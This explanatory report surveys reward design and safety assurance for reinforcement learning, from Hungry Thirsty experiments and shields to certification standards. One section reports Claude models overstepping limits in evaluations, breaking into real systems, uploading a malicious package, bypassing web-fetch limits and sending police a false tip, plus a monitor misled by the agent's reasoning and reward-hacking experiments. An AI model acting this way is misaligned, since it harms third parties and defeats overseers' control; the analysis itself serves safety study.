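Booth and colleagues tested this in a small grid world called Hungry Thirsty, with food in one corner and water in another. The agent is hungry unless it ate in the previous step, and it can eat only when it is not thirsty. At each step it becomes thirsty with probability 0.1. The true score is the number of steps, out of 200, in which the agent is not hungry. A reward function for this task consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or fed and thirsty or not.

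The researchers trained agents with 5,196 different rewards and ranked the rewards by the true score. They then changed one setting, such as the discount factor, and ranked them again. A correlation of 1 between the two rankings would mean they were identical, and 0 would mean they were unrelated.

| What changed | Rewards compared | Correlation between rankings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Discount factor, 0.99 to 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
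| Discount factor, 0.8 to 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 |
| Learning rate, 0.25 to 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| Learning algorithm (six pairs) | 107 | −0.08 to 0.25 |

How well a reward worked under one setting therefore barely predicted how well it would work under another. Each ranking used only ten training runs per reward, and chance differences between runs lower the correlation. But Booth and colleagues repeated the most extreme cases many more times, and the differences between settings remained. One reward gave +0.1 when the agent was fed and not thirsty, and −1 otherwise. Over 2,000 attempts at the task, its agents were fed for roughly 5,000 to 20,000 steps with a discount factor of 0.99, and for 87,000 to 102,000 steps with 0.8.

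Engineers often change the learning algorithm or its settings while developing a safety-critical system. A reward they tuned carefully for the old version may work badly with the new one, even though the requirements are the same.

### Thirty specialists and four numbers

Booth and colleagues then asked 30 people with experience or training in reinforcement learning, most of them doctoral students, to design a reward for Hungry Thirsty. Each had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings. The designers of the ten best agents received a $10 bonus.

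The researchers compared the best policy for the reward each participant submitted with the best policy for the true score. When food and water were in adjacent corners of the small grid, 83% of the rewards led to the right behaviour, but when they were in opposite corners, only 47% did.

The most common cause was misunderstanding how rewards add up. Most participants (83%) ranked the four situations from worst to best and gave each a number to match. One participant chose −1 for hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for fed but thirsty, and 1 for fed and not thirsty. With these rewards, an agent can earn 0.3 on most steps by standing at the water and drinking forever, without risking the −1 on the way to the food, even though each number looks sensible by itself. Only 30% of participants mentioned that the agent would add up its rewards over time.

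Nearly all (97%) also used shaping, although every available algorithm could learn from the true score alone. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) describes a later study with the game Lunar Lander, in which 10 of 11 participants likewise chose a reward with frequent feedback over one that mainly rewards the final result.

Booth and colleagues also report that 15 of 22 participants (68%) overfitted their reward to their algorithm. This figure is less convincing because chance could produce some of the differences they counted. They classed a reward as overfitted if one the participant had tried earlier did better by 20,000 fed steps, or 2% of the million training steps, with at least one of three standard algorithms. Other cases were clear, such as that of a participant who discarded a reward that scored 138,000 with a standard algorithm and submitted one that scored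 1,000.

The participants spent an hour in a grid world, whereas a team on a real engineering project would have months and colleagues to check its work. But the participants had only four numbers to choose, the true score was known, and the researchers could calculate the best policy exactly, advantages that the designer of a delivery vehicle does not have.

### Tools for checking a reward

Some participants may never have seen the layout that broke their reward, because the positions of food and water changed at random between training runs. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) addresses this problem with a program that chooses the next test. The program keeps many sets of weights that would explain the designer's rewards so far, and looks for the situation that would narrow them down the most. The current reward tends to cause bad driving in these situations.

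Researchers He and Dragan tried a method in which a program chooses the situations for testing a reward function. Fourteen robotics experts from their own institution worked on a simulated car that had to merge into the left lane. The experts set the weights of six terms, such as speed, distance from other cars and staying on the road, and revised them over four rounds. The researchers then tested the resulting rewards on new roads and counted seven kinds of violation, including collisions, leaving the road and stopping. The experts' rewards led to fewer violations when the program had chosen the test situations than when the situations were chosen at random or by picking the most crowded roads.

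Some of the most useful situations looked easy. In one, the car crashed on a road with only two other vehicles. In others, it narrowly avoided a collision without committing any of the seven violations, so a list of forbidden events would have missed the problem. But the method assumes that one set of weights is right for every road, and it can only propose situations that its simulator contains.

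Muslimani and colleagues check a reward without training an agent at all. A person who knows the task compares pairs of outcomes, and the program measures how often the reward ranks them the same way. If there are no ties, the score is

(pairs in agreement − pairs in disagreement) / all pairs

In their driving example, a safe trip has a return of 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. A gamble with a 90% chance of a safe trip and a 10% chance of a crash is then worth 4, so it ranks above staying parked under this reward. If the person disagrees with only that one of the six pairwise rankings, the score is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. A crash return of −100 would lower the gamble's value to −1, below staying parked, and raise the score to 1, the maximum.

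Eleven practitioners used this score to choose between rewards for Hungry Thirsty. They picked rewards that produced good agents 41% more often than when they saw only the rewards, and nine of the eleven preferred having the score. But the score depends on which pairs the person compares. The reward with −100 would still rank a 5% chance of a crash above staying parked, yet it could get a perfect score if none of the pairs included such a gamble. The score also gives a disagreement about a slightly late delivery the same weight as one about a death.

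### Rewards written by language models

Designers can now use a language model for the trial and error. The model reads a description of the task and writes several reward functions as code. A program trains an agent with each one, and the model uses the results to revise the best. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), from researchers at Anthropic, its Fellows Program and the University of Edinburgh, compares six such methods on simulated robots. In one round of a button-pressing task, success rates ranged from 0% to 89% across eight rewards.

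Rewards from these methods typically lead to much higher benchmark scores than rewards that people write. However, the benchmark score is often itself a reward that somebody designed, and it can be wrong too. In a task where a robot scratches a patient's itch, one agent scored well even though it at one point pressed on the simulated arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. The agent scored poorly on a separate measure of the patient's preferences, but the search for a better reward had not used that measure.

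Two of the researchers also watched recordings and rated whether the robots had done their tasks and whether they had done them in the expected way. Their ratings of success correlated well with the benchmark for simple arm movements (0.78), but less well for robots that assist patients (0.36) and humanoid robots (0.26). Of 67 agents that learned to walk or crawl, nine reached at least 75% of the benchmark's reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. To show that the benchmark was at fault, the researchers wrote two simple programs by hand that scored about as well by hopping backwards or rocking in place.

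An odd gait is not necessarily dangerous, and the study had only two raters, both of whom worked on the project. The force on the patient's arm is more serious evidence because it breaks a requirement nobody would dispute. That force is also hard to see on video, which is a problem for methods that use another model to judge recordings. In this study, such a model scored clips in which the camera angle hid the outcome, and people had to notice the mistake.

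### Rewards learned from people

Engineers can also train a neural network to predict reward from human demonstrations or people's choices between pairs of outcomes. This avoids setting the weights by hand, but the network may be wrong in situations that its training data rarely covered. Fluri, Lang and Abate (2024) prove in *The Perils Of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that a sufficiently low average error guarantees a good policy in the worst case. But an error that looks low may not be low enough, because training the agent changes which situations it encounters.

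Suppose a company has a million recorded moments of driving, and in 1,000 of them a vehicle squeezes past a cyclist. If the learned reward is 10 points too high in those moments and correct everywhere else, its average error is only 0.01 points. An agent trained on this reward can learn to squeeze past every cyclist it meets, and the reward will be 10 points too high each time.

Knox and colleagues note that there is no apparent way to evaluate a learned reward without already knowing the true one, and they consider it unacceptable to trust such a reward blindly in a safety-critical system. Their checks can still provide a partial test. An engineer can use the learned reward network to calculate the returns of a completed trip, a parked vehicle and a crash, then work out the break-even risk. The crash return is likely to be the least reliable, since recordings of ordinary driving contain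 few crashes.

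## Safeguards outside the reward in fielded systems

Engineers who do not fully trust a reward can still check each action before a machine carries it out. A shield, a component separate from the reward, automates this check and blocks or replaces actions that could break a stated safety rule. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) explains how to build a shield that works with almost any learning algorithm.

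### Building a shield for a water tank

The method needs a safety rule and an abstract model of the surroundings. Any violation of the rule must show up after a finite number of steps, as a collision or a missed stop sign does. Engineers can write such rules in temporal logic. The abstract model lists what the surroundings might do next. It can leave out probabilities and anything the rule does not depend on, but it must include every relevant event that can happen.

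In an example from Alshiekh and colleagues, an agent opens and closes the inlet valve of a hot-water tank and tries to use as little energy as possible. Nobody knows exactly how energy use depends on the water level, so the agent learns this from its reward. The safety rule is that the tank must never run dry or reach its capacity of 100 litres. After each change, the valve must also keep its position for at least three seconds to limit wear.

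In the model, between 0 and 1 litre flows out each second. Between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second while the valve is open, and none while it is closed. If we count in whole litres and seconds, the level has to stay between 1 and 99 litres.

A computer then works out the states from which the agent can keep to the rule forever. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) defines a safe state as one where some strategy stays within safe states whatever the environment does. The calculation resembles solving a game against an opponent who always picks the worst flows that the model allows. The computer starts with every state that does not break the rule. It removes the states from which every available action might lead outside the remaining set, and repeats this until there are no more states to remove.

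In the tank example, a state consists of the water level, the valve's position and how many more seconds the valve must stay in that position. The first round removes levels 98 and 99 if the valve must stay open for at least another second, because 2 more litres could flow in. It also removes level 1 if the valve must stay closed. The second round removes levels 96 and 97 if the valve must stay open for two more seconds, because after one second the tank could be in a state that the first round removed. For the same reason, it removes level 2 if the valve must stay closed for two more seconds. The third round removes nothing.

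The shield permits an action only if it leads to one of the remaining states for every possible flow. When the valve is free to move, this gives the following filter:

| Valve now | Water level in litres | Permitted actions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Closed | 1 | Open |
| Closed | 2 to 93 | Open or stay closed |
| Closed | 94 to 99 | Stay closed |
| Open | 1 to 3 | Stay open |
| Open | 4 to 97 | Close or stay open |
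| Open | 98 to 99 | Close |

At 94 litres the tank still has room, but opening the valve commits the agent to three seconds of inflow, which could bring the level to 100. Alshiekh and colleagues compare this with a car heading for a cliff, which has to brake long before the edge. Their version of the game has 602 states, and a desktop computer built the shield in less than a second.

### What the filter guarantees

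A shield can act before the agent chooses an action, by giving it a list of permitted actions, or afterwards, by replacing only unsafe choices. Engineers can add the second kind to an agent that has already been trained, and the agent needs no information about the shield.

When a shield replaces an action during training, the designer can either penalize the agent for its original choice or give it the reward that the replacement earned. If the agent gets the replacement's reward, it may keep choosing the unsafe action because the shield always corrects it. Even a penalty does not guarantee that the final policy avoids unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay on after training.

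Alshiekh and colleagues prove that if the abstract model is correct, the agent never breaks the rule and always has at least one permitted action. They also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible, because it forbids an action only if some environment consistent with the model could then force a violation. Neither result depends on the reward or how well the agent has learned. The shield works from the first step of training, whereas a Lagrange multiplier rises only after harm occurs.

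In one simulation, a car learned to drive around a block of buildings. The agent without a shield was still crashing at the end of training, while the shielded agent never crashed and learned faster. In a small grid world, an agent given large penalties for unsafe actions never reached the highest reward, but a shielded agent did. In the video game Seaquest, where a submarine has to surface before its oxygen runs out, a shield prevented all violations without changing the agent's performance.

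All of these tests took place in simulation, and the shields in the grid worlds had an exact model of their surroundings. The tests are good evidence that the method works when its assumptions hold, but they do not show how often those assumptions hold on real equipment.

A shield is suited to enforcing three of the delivery vehicle's five requirements, the rules on collisions, stop signs and double lines. It can enforce the lane rule as a fixed budget for each trip, but not as an average over many trips. Arriving soon has to remain in the reward, because a vehicle that parks in front of a stop sign forever breaks no rule that a shield can enforce.

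The shield can also become too large, because its number of states can reach the number in the abstract model multiplied by the number of memory states in the rules. A rule like "never exceed the speed limit" needs no memory, but the stop-sign rule has to record whether the vehicle still needs to stop, which doubles the total. With twenty rules of that kind, the shield could have about a million times as many states as the model.

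### Wrong models and cautious models

If the water pressure rises and up to 3 litres per second flow into the tank, the shield still permits the agent to open the valve at 93 litres, and the level could reach 102 three seconds later. Alshiekh and colleagues call the need for a model the main downside of their approach, but they argue that it is unavoidable because nobody can say which actions are unsafe without some knowledge of the environment.

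In their construction, if an observation contradicts the model, the game counts as won from then on, because the shield only has to work where the model is correct. Every later action then counts as winning too, so the shield stops blocking actions just when engineers have learned that their model is wrong. The proof still holds, but engineers using the shield on real equipment would probably want such an observation to trigger an alarm and a shutdown.

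A model can also be too cautious. If it allows a pedestrian to appear directly in front of the delivery vehicle at any moment, the vehicle is never safe while moving, and the shield keeps it in the depot. Engineers have to add an assumption, for example that pedestrians move at no more than 3 metres per second and do not appear from nowhere. Like the collision penalty in the reward, this assumption determines which risks the vehicle takes, but it is much easier to check because engineers can compare it with recordings of real pedestrians.

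The shield also relies on sensors to detect what is on the road. Omi and colleagues point out that a self-driving car can identify a detected object as a pedestrian only with some probability. If the sensors miss a cyclist, the shield will not stop the car from hitting that cyclist.

Omi and colleagues also warn that guarantees based on simplified models can fail in complex real systems. Their own safeguard, a reward machine that penalises the agent for reaching an unsafe state, needs no model of the environment. This avoids modelling errors, but the safeguard works through the reward and does not block unsafe actions. It is designed to minimise violations during training, while a shield with a correct model prevents them entirely.

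### Backup controllers

Calculating every safe state is often impractical for a machine with continuous speeds and positions. Engineers can instead use a simple, well-tested backup controller that takes over near a limit. This controller needs only one manoeuvre that ends safely, such as braking to a standstill.

At each step, a monitor calculates whether the backup could still prevent a violation after the worst action that the learned controller might take next. If it could, the learned controller stays in charge for another step. Otherwise the backup takes over. For a vehicle approaching a stationary van, the learned controller may continue as long as

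distance to the van ≥ distance covered in the next step + v² / (2b)

where v is the speed at the end of that step and b is how hard the brakes can slow the vehicle.

Suppose the delivery vehicle is travelling at 10 metres per second and can brake at 6 metres per second squared. In one step of a tenth of a second, the learned controller could accelerate to 10.25 metres per second and cover about 1 metre. Stopping from that speed takes another 8.8 metres, so the backup has to take over if the van is less than 9.8 metres away.

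With this arrangement, engineers have to verify only the monitor, the brakes and the assumptions behind the formula, which is far less work than verifying the neural network. For any rule the backup can enforce, this reduces the third difficulty, which is showing that a trained agent meets its requirements.

The monitor still depends on its assumptions about the road. On ice, the vehicle might brake at only 1 metre per second squared and need about 53 metres to stop. A monitor designed for a dry road would start braking 9.8 metres from the van, and the vehicle would hit it at about 9 metres per second. The backup is also more restrictive than a full shield, since it brakes even where the vehicle could safely have steered around the van. Some machines also can't use stopping as a backup. An aircraft, for example, needs a backup that keeps it flying.

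### Learned controllers on real equipment

In 2018, Google gave a learned system direct control of cooling in some of its data centres. Every five minutes, neural networks predicted how different settings would affect energy use. The system then chose the settings with the lowest predicted energy use among those that met the operators' safety constraints. It discarded actions whose effects it could not predict confidently, and a local control system checked the rest against its own limits. Operators could take back control at any time. Google reported that the system cut the energy used for cooling by about 30% on average.

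The objective was to minimise energy use, and the limits that protected the equipment were kept separate from it. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, later tested reinforcement learning on the cooling systems of two other facilities and reported energy savings of 9% and 13%.

A fusion experiment came closer to relying on reward. In 2022, DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center reported that a policy trained in simulation had controlled the 19 magnetic coils of a tokamak, a ring-shaped machine that confines hot plasma. The reward combined errors in the plasma's shape, position and current into one number. During training, the researchers also used rewards and early termination to keep the policy away from conditions that the simulator modelled badly. On the real machine, a conventional controller created the plasma before the learned policy took over. The task is demanding, but each plasma lasts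 a few seconds at most, and the researchers can try again after a failure.

The X-62A is a modified two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force and the defence research agency DARPA have flown with learned controllers, including in practice dogfights against a crewed F-16. Safety pilots on board could switch the controller off. DARPA reported 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, and said that the pilots did not have to use the switch during the dogfights. Even if they had not needed it on any of the 21 flights, that record would be statistically compatible with needing it once in every seven or eight flights. The result is encouraging, but it is far from showing that the aircraft no longer needs safety pilots.

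Operators have more reason to publish such results when a controller works than when they abandon it, so the published cases are not a random sample. None of these operators published a comparison with the same controller running on its reward alone, so nobody can tell how many failures the safeguards prevented.

It is also unclear why operators keep these safeguards. Engineers may consider reward alone too dangerous, regulators may insist on separate protection, or keeping a safeguard may be cheaper than removing it. For example, a data centre already has a local control system with its own limits, and a two-seat aircraft already has room for a pilot. Operators' choices are fairly good evidence of what engineers will trust, but weaker evidence of what a carefully designed reward could achieve.

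### Language-model agents in real computer systems

Detailed public accounts of failures are rarer. Anthropic has published several since July 2026. Its Claude language models can act as agents that run commands and visit websites.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests of their hacking skills. Each model had to retrieve a hidden piece of text from a simulated target. The prompt stated that the model had no internet access, but an error in the testing partner's set-up had left the connection open.

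In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public repository for Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target and deleted some of the company's records. An internal research model broke into one outside system but stopped after concluding that the system was real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked third parties after it tried and failed several times to abandon its task.

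Such events were rare. Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet, according to Fortune (2026). It found three of the incidents in six runs, or about one run in 23,500. If all the runs had been comparable, a tester who looked at 1,000 of them would have had a 4% chance of seeing an attack.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that the company had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. The prompts did not say which systems the model could attack. "You do not have internet access" only describes the environment, so if it is false, it does not forbid the model from using the internet. Anthropic now asks testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead, a requirement that someone can check against the logs.

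### Evidence on the role of the training reward

Anthropic has not shown that a particular reward caused any of the four incidents, and the investigators found no single root cause. Anthropic looked most closely at what it calls biased reasoning, the tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way allows the task to continue. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation despite strong signs that it was not.

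Milder versions did occur in training. Five models recognised a constraint and then argued their way around it in about 2% to 4% of their training episodes. These rates did not rise during training, whereas one would expect a rise if the reward strongly encouraged the behaviour. In about 0.025% of its episodes, Mythos 5 justified a reckless or dishonest act by saying that its surroundings were simulated. In those episodes, it was right about the simulation. They were concentrated in certain tasks that involved using a computer's graphical interface, some of which lacked their intended solution because of flaws in the set-up. This behaviour also became less common during training, which suggests that the rewards did not strengthen it overall, though they may have kept it from disappearing.

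An experiment gives stronger evidence that faulty rewards can produce such behaviour. Anthropic trained a model on 80 tasks that let it earn reward by cheating, then put it in a simplified simulation of an earlier incident in which OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. The model carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while the eight ordinary Claude models never did.

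In a spring 2026 review, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of its ordinary training environments for problems including rewards open to cheating, broken tasks and wrong settings. It hypothesizes that such defects partly explain the incidents. That is plausible, but the experiment used a far higher concentration of faulty tasks than normal training does.

For Mythos 5, Anthropic built training environments with impossible tasks, where the model earned reward only by accepting failure. It removed them from the training of the final version, partly because they seemed to make the model lazy, and added a penalty for asking the user unnecessary questions. Employees found that version more useful.

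In a later comparison, the researchers started from the same half-trained model and continued training with a wider range of these environments. They scored the severity of biased reasoning in simulated tests from 1 to 10, where 10 is worst. The average fell from about 5.2 to 2.8 with the additional environments, but only to 4.1 in the final Mythos 5. Anthropic now considers the removal a mistake that probably contributed to the model's behaviour.

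This comparison shows that what developers reward can affect one of the tendencies behind the incident, but not that the missing environments would have prevented the attack on PyPI.

### Monitors that an agent can persuade

Anthropic also tested whether safeguards from its other systems would have stopped the three incidents it had studied in depth. One safeguard, used in its released models, blocks requests related to hacking. Another, called auto mode, checks each of a coding agent's actions before it runs. A third reviews records afterwards.

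| Safeguard | Mythos 5 | Internal research model | Opus 4.7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hacking filter in released models | Would have stopped it | Would have stopped it | Would have stopped it |
| Actions that auto mode would have blocked | 66% | 7% | 55% |
| Review of records afterwards | Would probably have missed it | Would have caught it | Would have caught it |

The testers had switched off the hacking filter because it would have made a test of hacking skills impossible. Auto mode failed to block the internal model's run, perhaps because the run looked like an ordinary exercise, which auto mode had been instructed not to block.

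The third safeguard, a language model that reads the agent's actions and written reasoning, failed in a more worrying way. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because the repeated statements about a simulation led it to classify the actions as harmless. When the researchers removed the reasoning and showed it only the instructions, actions and results, it flagged about 50%.

A shield like the one Alshiekh and colleagues describe does not take the agent's reasons as input, so no argument can influence it. But it requires an abstract model of everything relevant that could happen next, and nobody has one for the internet. Anthropic has since installed monitors that can block an action before it runs, as a shield placed after the agent's choice does. They can also end the task and alert a person. In Anthropic's tests, the monitors reliably caught the behaviour from the incidents,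 but the evidence for their protection comes from such tests, not from a proof.

Blocking all outside connections comes closer to a real shield, because the rule is simple and does not depend on understanding the agent's plan. But it works only if the block is configured correctly, which it was not in these four incidents.

Lists of prohibited actions can be incomplete too. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) described further cases on real websites, including some that belonged to US government agencies. In one, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and carry out tasks on randomly chosen web pages, and it sent a police department a made-up tip about an unsolved killing. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions prohibited actions such as logging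 in, making purchases and entering personal data, but not submitting forms. The police system marked the tip as spam.

The instructions did not include a rule to leave the form alone, a gap that resembles a missing term in a reward. Because the gap was in the instructions, the case is not evidence of a faulty training reward. In other cases, Claude used link-shortening services to get around the limits of its tool for fetching web pages. Anthropic judged all of these actions much less serious than the break-ins and reported minimal effects.

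*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic responded by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations. This protects real websites but makes the tests harder to interpret. In a simulated version of the hacking exercise, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only when they had stated, correctly, that their surroundings were fake.

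## What safety assurance and law require

A company that wants to put a vehicle on public roads or a controller in an airliner usually has to convince a regulator or an independent assessor that its safeguards are enough, whereas the operators of a data centre or a fusion experiment can largely decide this for themselves. *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (Tambon, Laberge and colleagues, 2021) describes certification as a third party's written assurance that a product conforms to specified requirements. A high return in training is not evidence that a product meets those requirements.

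### From hazards to an assurance case

Conventional safety engineering begins with hazards, the situations that could lead to harm. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), engineers take each function of a system and ask what would happen if it came too late, too early, too strongly or not at all. They then write requirements to prevent the hazards, assign each requirement to a part of the design, and test it. For the delivery vehicle with hand-written software, one such chain might look like this:

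| Link | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Hazard | The vehicle enters a junction without stopping and hits a cyclist |
| Requirement | Stand still at the stop line before entering |
| Part of the design | A software module that holds the brakes until the speed has been zero |
| Test | 500 approaches at different speeds, some in rain or darkness |
| Result | The vehicle stopped every time |

Engineers also trace backwards from code to requirements. Code that does not trace to any requirement performs a function that nobody asked for. DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, requires tracing in both directions. For the most critical software, it also requires tests showing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

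An assurance case combines the results into an argument. Its top claim might be that the vehicle is acceptably safe for delivering parcels in one town in daylight. Engineers divide this into smaller claims, typically one for each hazard, and support each with evidence. An assessor can object to a particular step, for example because none of the 500 approaches involved snow, or because the list of hazards leaves out children on scooters.

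### Where a reward breaks the chain

Under reward-only specification, whether the vehicle stops at a sign depends on the 50-point penalty, the reward lost through delay and the length of the stop. An assessor therefore has to trace this requirement, like the other four, to the whole reward. Berducci and Grosu call determining the relative importance of driving requirements "a highly non-trivial task". Their constrained MDP makes each safety requirement traceable to its own limit, which an assessor can read roughly as a permitted probability of failure.

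The link from the reward to the trained network is harder to restore, because no separate part of the network handles stop signs. Code coverage tests don't help much, because a single input can exercise nearly every neuron. Engineers also can't search the network for functions that no requirement calls for, such as stopping at white lines instead of stop signs.

Other kinds of machine learning share this problem. EASA (2026), the European Union's aviation safety agency, acknowledges that the behaviour of data-driven systems may be "difficult to describe fully through flow-down of requirements". But in supervised learning, where a network learns from labelled examples, an assessor can at least check whether the labels are right, whereas a reward function provides no list of correct actions to check.

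Changes also take more work to assure. If engineers rewrite a stop-sign module, they can retest that module and whatever interacts with it. If they raise the penalty from 50 to 100 and retrain, every weight in the network may change, and the earlier results for pedestrians and lane-keeping apply to a network the company no longer uses. Designers who adjust rewards by trial and error would have to discard their evidence each time.

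### AMLAS-RL and its example vehicle

*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* presents AMLAS-RL, a method from the University of York for building an assurance case around a learned policy. The argument rests on the development process and on tests of the policy, not on tracing requirements into the network. Each of the method's six stages produces part of the argument, and engineers may have to return to an earlier stage if one fails.

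The running example is a simulated two-wheeled vehicle that carries goods to a target. Eight zones on the way could damage the load, and there is one obstacle. The vehicle starts with 250 units of energy and uses one per step.

In Stage 1, the engineers set the scope by describing the operating conditions and deciding what the vehicle must do. In a HAZOP, they find that spending about 20 steps in the unsafe zones over a whole mission would put the load at substantial risk. The resulting requirements are that the vehicle reaches the target before its energy runs out with a probability of at least 0.6, spends no more than 20 steps in unsafe zones, and hits the obstacle on at most 10% of missions. (The paper's wording of the collision requirement is ambiguous, but its checks use a 10% limit.) AMLAS-RL assumes that such system requirements are correct and leaves the evidence for them to the wider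 safety case.

Stage 2 turns them into requirements for the learned component. Because the agent controls the whole vehicle, they carry over unchanged. The engineers then consider how to encode each requirement in a reward. They flag the limits on unsafe zones and collisions to the training team, since both can conflict with reaching the target. The team can then choose between penalties and a constrained MDP, with the requirements already fixed in writing.

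Stage 3 covers data. Reinforcement learning has no fixed dataset, so the engineers have to assess whatever generates the agent's experience, usually a simulator. They check whether it matches the real sensors and dynamics, covers the operating conditions, and lets the agent revisit important states often enough. They also write plans for training and internal testing. A separate team writes a verification plan that the developers do not see, which makes it harder to tune the reward to pass a particular test.

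In stage 4, the developers write the reward and train the policy. The example reward gives points for progress towards the target and is meant to subtract 0.1 points for each step in an unsafe zone and 10 points for a collision. It includes none of the thresholds from stage 1. The penalty for the 21st step in an unsafe zone is the same as for the first, and the penalty for one collision equals that for 100 such steps. In 1,000 internal trials, the vehicle reached the target in time on 60.2% of missions, so the developers passed the policy on.

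Stage 5 is independent verification. The team ran 500 missions with random layouts and 250 that started within 0.3 metres of the obstacle.

| Requirement | Random missions | Missions starting near the obstacle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reach the target in time on at least 60% of missions | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Spend at most 20 steps in unsafe zones | 15.5 on average | 23.5 on average |
| Hit the obstacle on at most 10% of missions | 5.4% | 7.6% |

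The verification team concluded that the vehicle fails the success and unsafe-zone requirements when it starts near the obstacle, and recommended going back to stage 3. The developers had found nothing wrong in their own trials, and an independent test is meant to catch failures they miss.

Some of these verdicts are better supported than others. The internal result does not establish a 60% success rate, because a vehicle with a true rate of 59% would score at least 60.2% in more than a fifth of such 1,000-mission tests. The 57.6% result is equally weak evidence of failure, because a vehicle with a true rate of exactly 60% would score that low or lower in about a quarter of 250-mission tests. The limit on unsafe zones applies to every mission, but the team checked only the average. A vehicle that spent 50 steps in the zones on three missions in ten and none on the rest would pass.

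The team also built a simplified probabilistic model from 5,000 simulated trials and used a program to check whether it met the requirements. The printed formula for the success requirement uses the code for a collision instead of the one for reaching the target, so as written it requires a crash on at least 60% of missions. The printed reward has a similar error, a double negative that would give the vehicle points for collisions. The reported results suggest that neither error affected the experiment. A reader can find the mistake in the formula by comparing it with the written requirement, but can't check in the same way whether 0.1 points per step is the right penalty, because the requirement does not imply any particular number.

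In Stage 6, engineers test the policy inside the complete system and log erroneous behaviour, including the sequence of states that led to each failure. The example vehicle did not qualify for this stage. If a later version failed here, the engineers might add a shield.

AMLAS-RL calls for written requirements, a justification of the training conditions, a record of how the developers designed the reward, test results from two teams, and a log of failures. Engineers must still judge how many trials are enough, which situations need their own tests, and how closely a simulator has to match the world. The last question doesn't arise in the paper's example because its vehicle exists only in the simulator. The researchers plan to repeat the study with a physical robot.

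### Aviation

EASA's March 2024 guidance on machine learning covers systems that assist people or work with them under their oversight. It postpones reinforcement learning, which "will be further addressed in a next update". Applicants must confirm that their system cannot learn during operation, since systems that can "will not be accepted by EASA at this stage". Even for supervised learning, EASA initially excludes components at the two highest assurance levels for aircraft, which apply where a failure could have catastrophic or hazardous effects.

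One of the guidance's requirements resembles the problem of reward design. Applicants have to document their choice of loss function, the quantity that training minimises, "describing the link to the performance metrics". For a supervised network, they can explain how the loss measures distance from the correct labels. For the delivery vehicle, they would have to explain how 50 points relates to the share of stop signs it obeys.

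EASA's draft of the next edition does include reinforcement learning. EASA (2026) released the draft in June and accepted comments until 12 August. It also covers advanced automation, where a person may supervise from a distance or not at all, so it is the first edition that could apply to a drone that flies itself.

Formal rules are further behind. EASA has proposed detailed specifications in response to the EU's AI Act. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, public comments closed in March 2026, EASA had not responded to them as of September, and a second proposal will apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation. EUROCAE and SAE, which write technical standards for the industry, are also preparing a joint standard. Their working group planned to limit the first edition to supervised learning and exclude systems that keep learning in service.

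The teaching case *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control* describes an arrangement that would be easier to assure. The agent's policy stays fixed during an operational trial, and a human controller decides whether to issue each clearance it recommends. The case suggests showing the controller the agent's estimate of future reward as a sign of confidence. However, the reward combines route-keeping, separation from other aircraft and smooth flight, so a high estimate might only mean that the route is direct and smooth. The controller mainly needs to know whether the aircraft will stay apart.

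### Road vehicles and medical devices

ISO 26262, the main functional safety standard for cars, covers malfunctions such as a broken sensor or a software bug. A learned policy can also cause harm while working exactly as trained. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, but Tambon and colleagues found that it lacked strict criteria for weaknesses specific to machine learning. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends both standards to AI. It requires developers to derive safety requirements for the AI component, build an assurance argument and plan measures for when the vehicle is in operation.

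UL 4600, an American standard for vehicles that drive without human supervision, also requires a safety case. It lists many topics that the case must address but sets no pass mark or minimum test distance. Neither ISO/PAS 8800 nor UL 4600 is limited to supervised learning, so a company may use reinforcement learning under them if it can argue convincingly that the resulting system is safe.

Medical regulation has gone furthest in allowing for changes after approval. Since December 2024, final guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration has let manufacturers of AI-enabled devices submit a "predetermined change control plan", which describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will test them and what effect they could have. Once the agency has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. Such a plan could probably cover an insulin pump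 that adjusts one setting within a tested range, but probably not an agent that invents new dosing strategies, because nobody could describe its changes in advance.

Berducci and Grosu propose an algorithm that checks such updates using data collected under the old policy. It estimates how the new policy would perform and accepts it only if the policy is highly likely to stay within the safety limits. This avoids trying out an unsafe policy on real people. But the old policy's data contain little about actions it rarely took, so a large change in behaviour is hard to approve this way.

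### The EU AI Act after the 2026 changes

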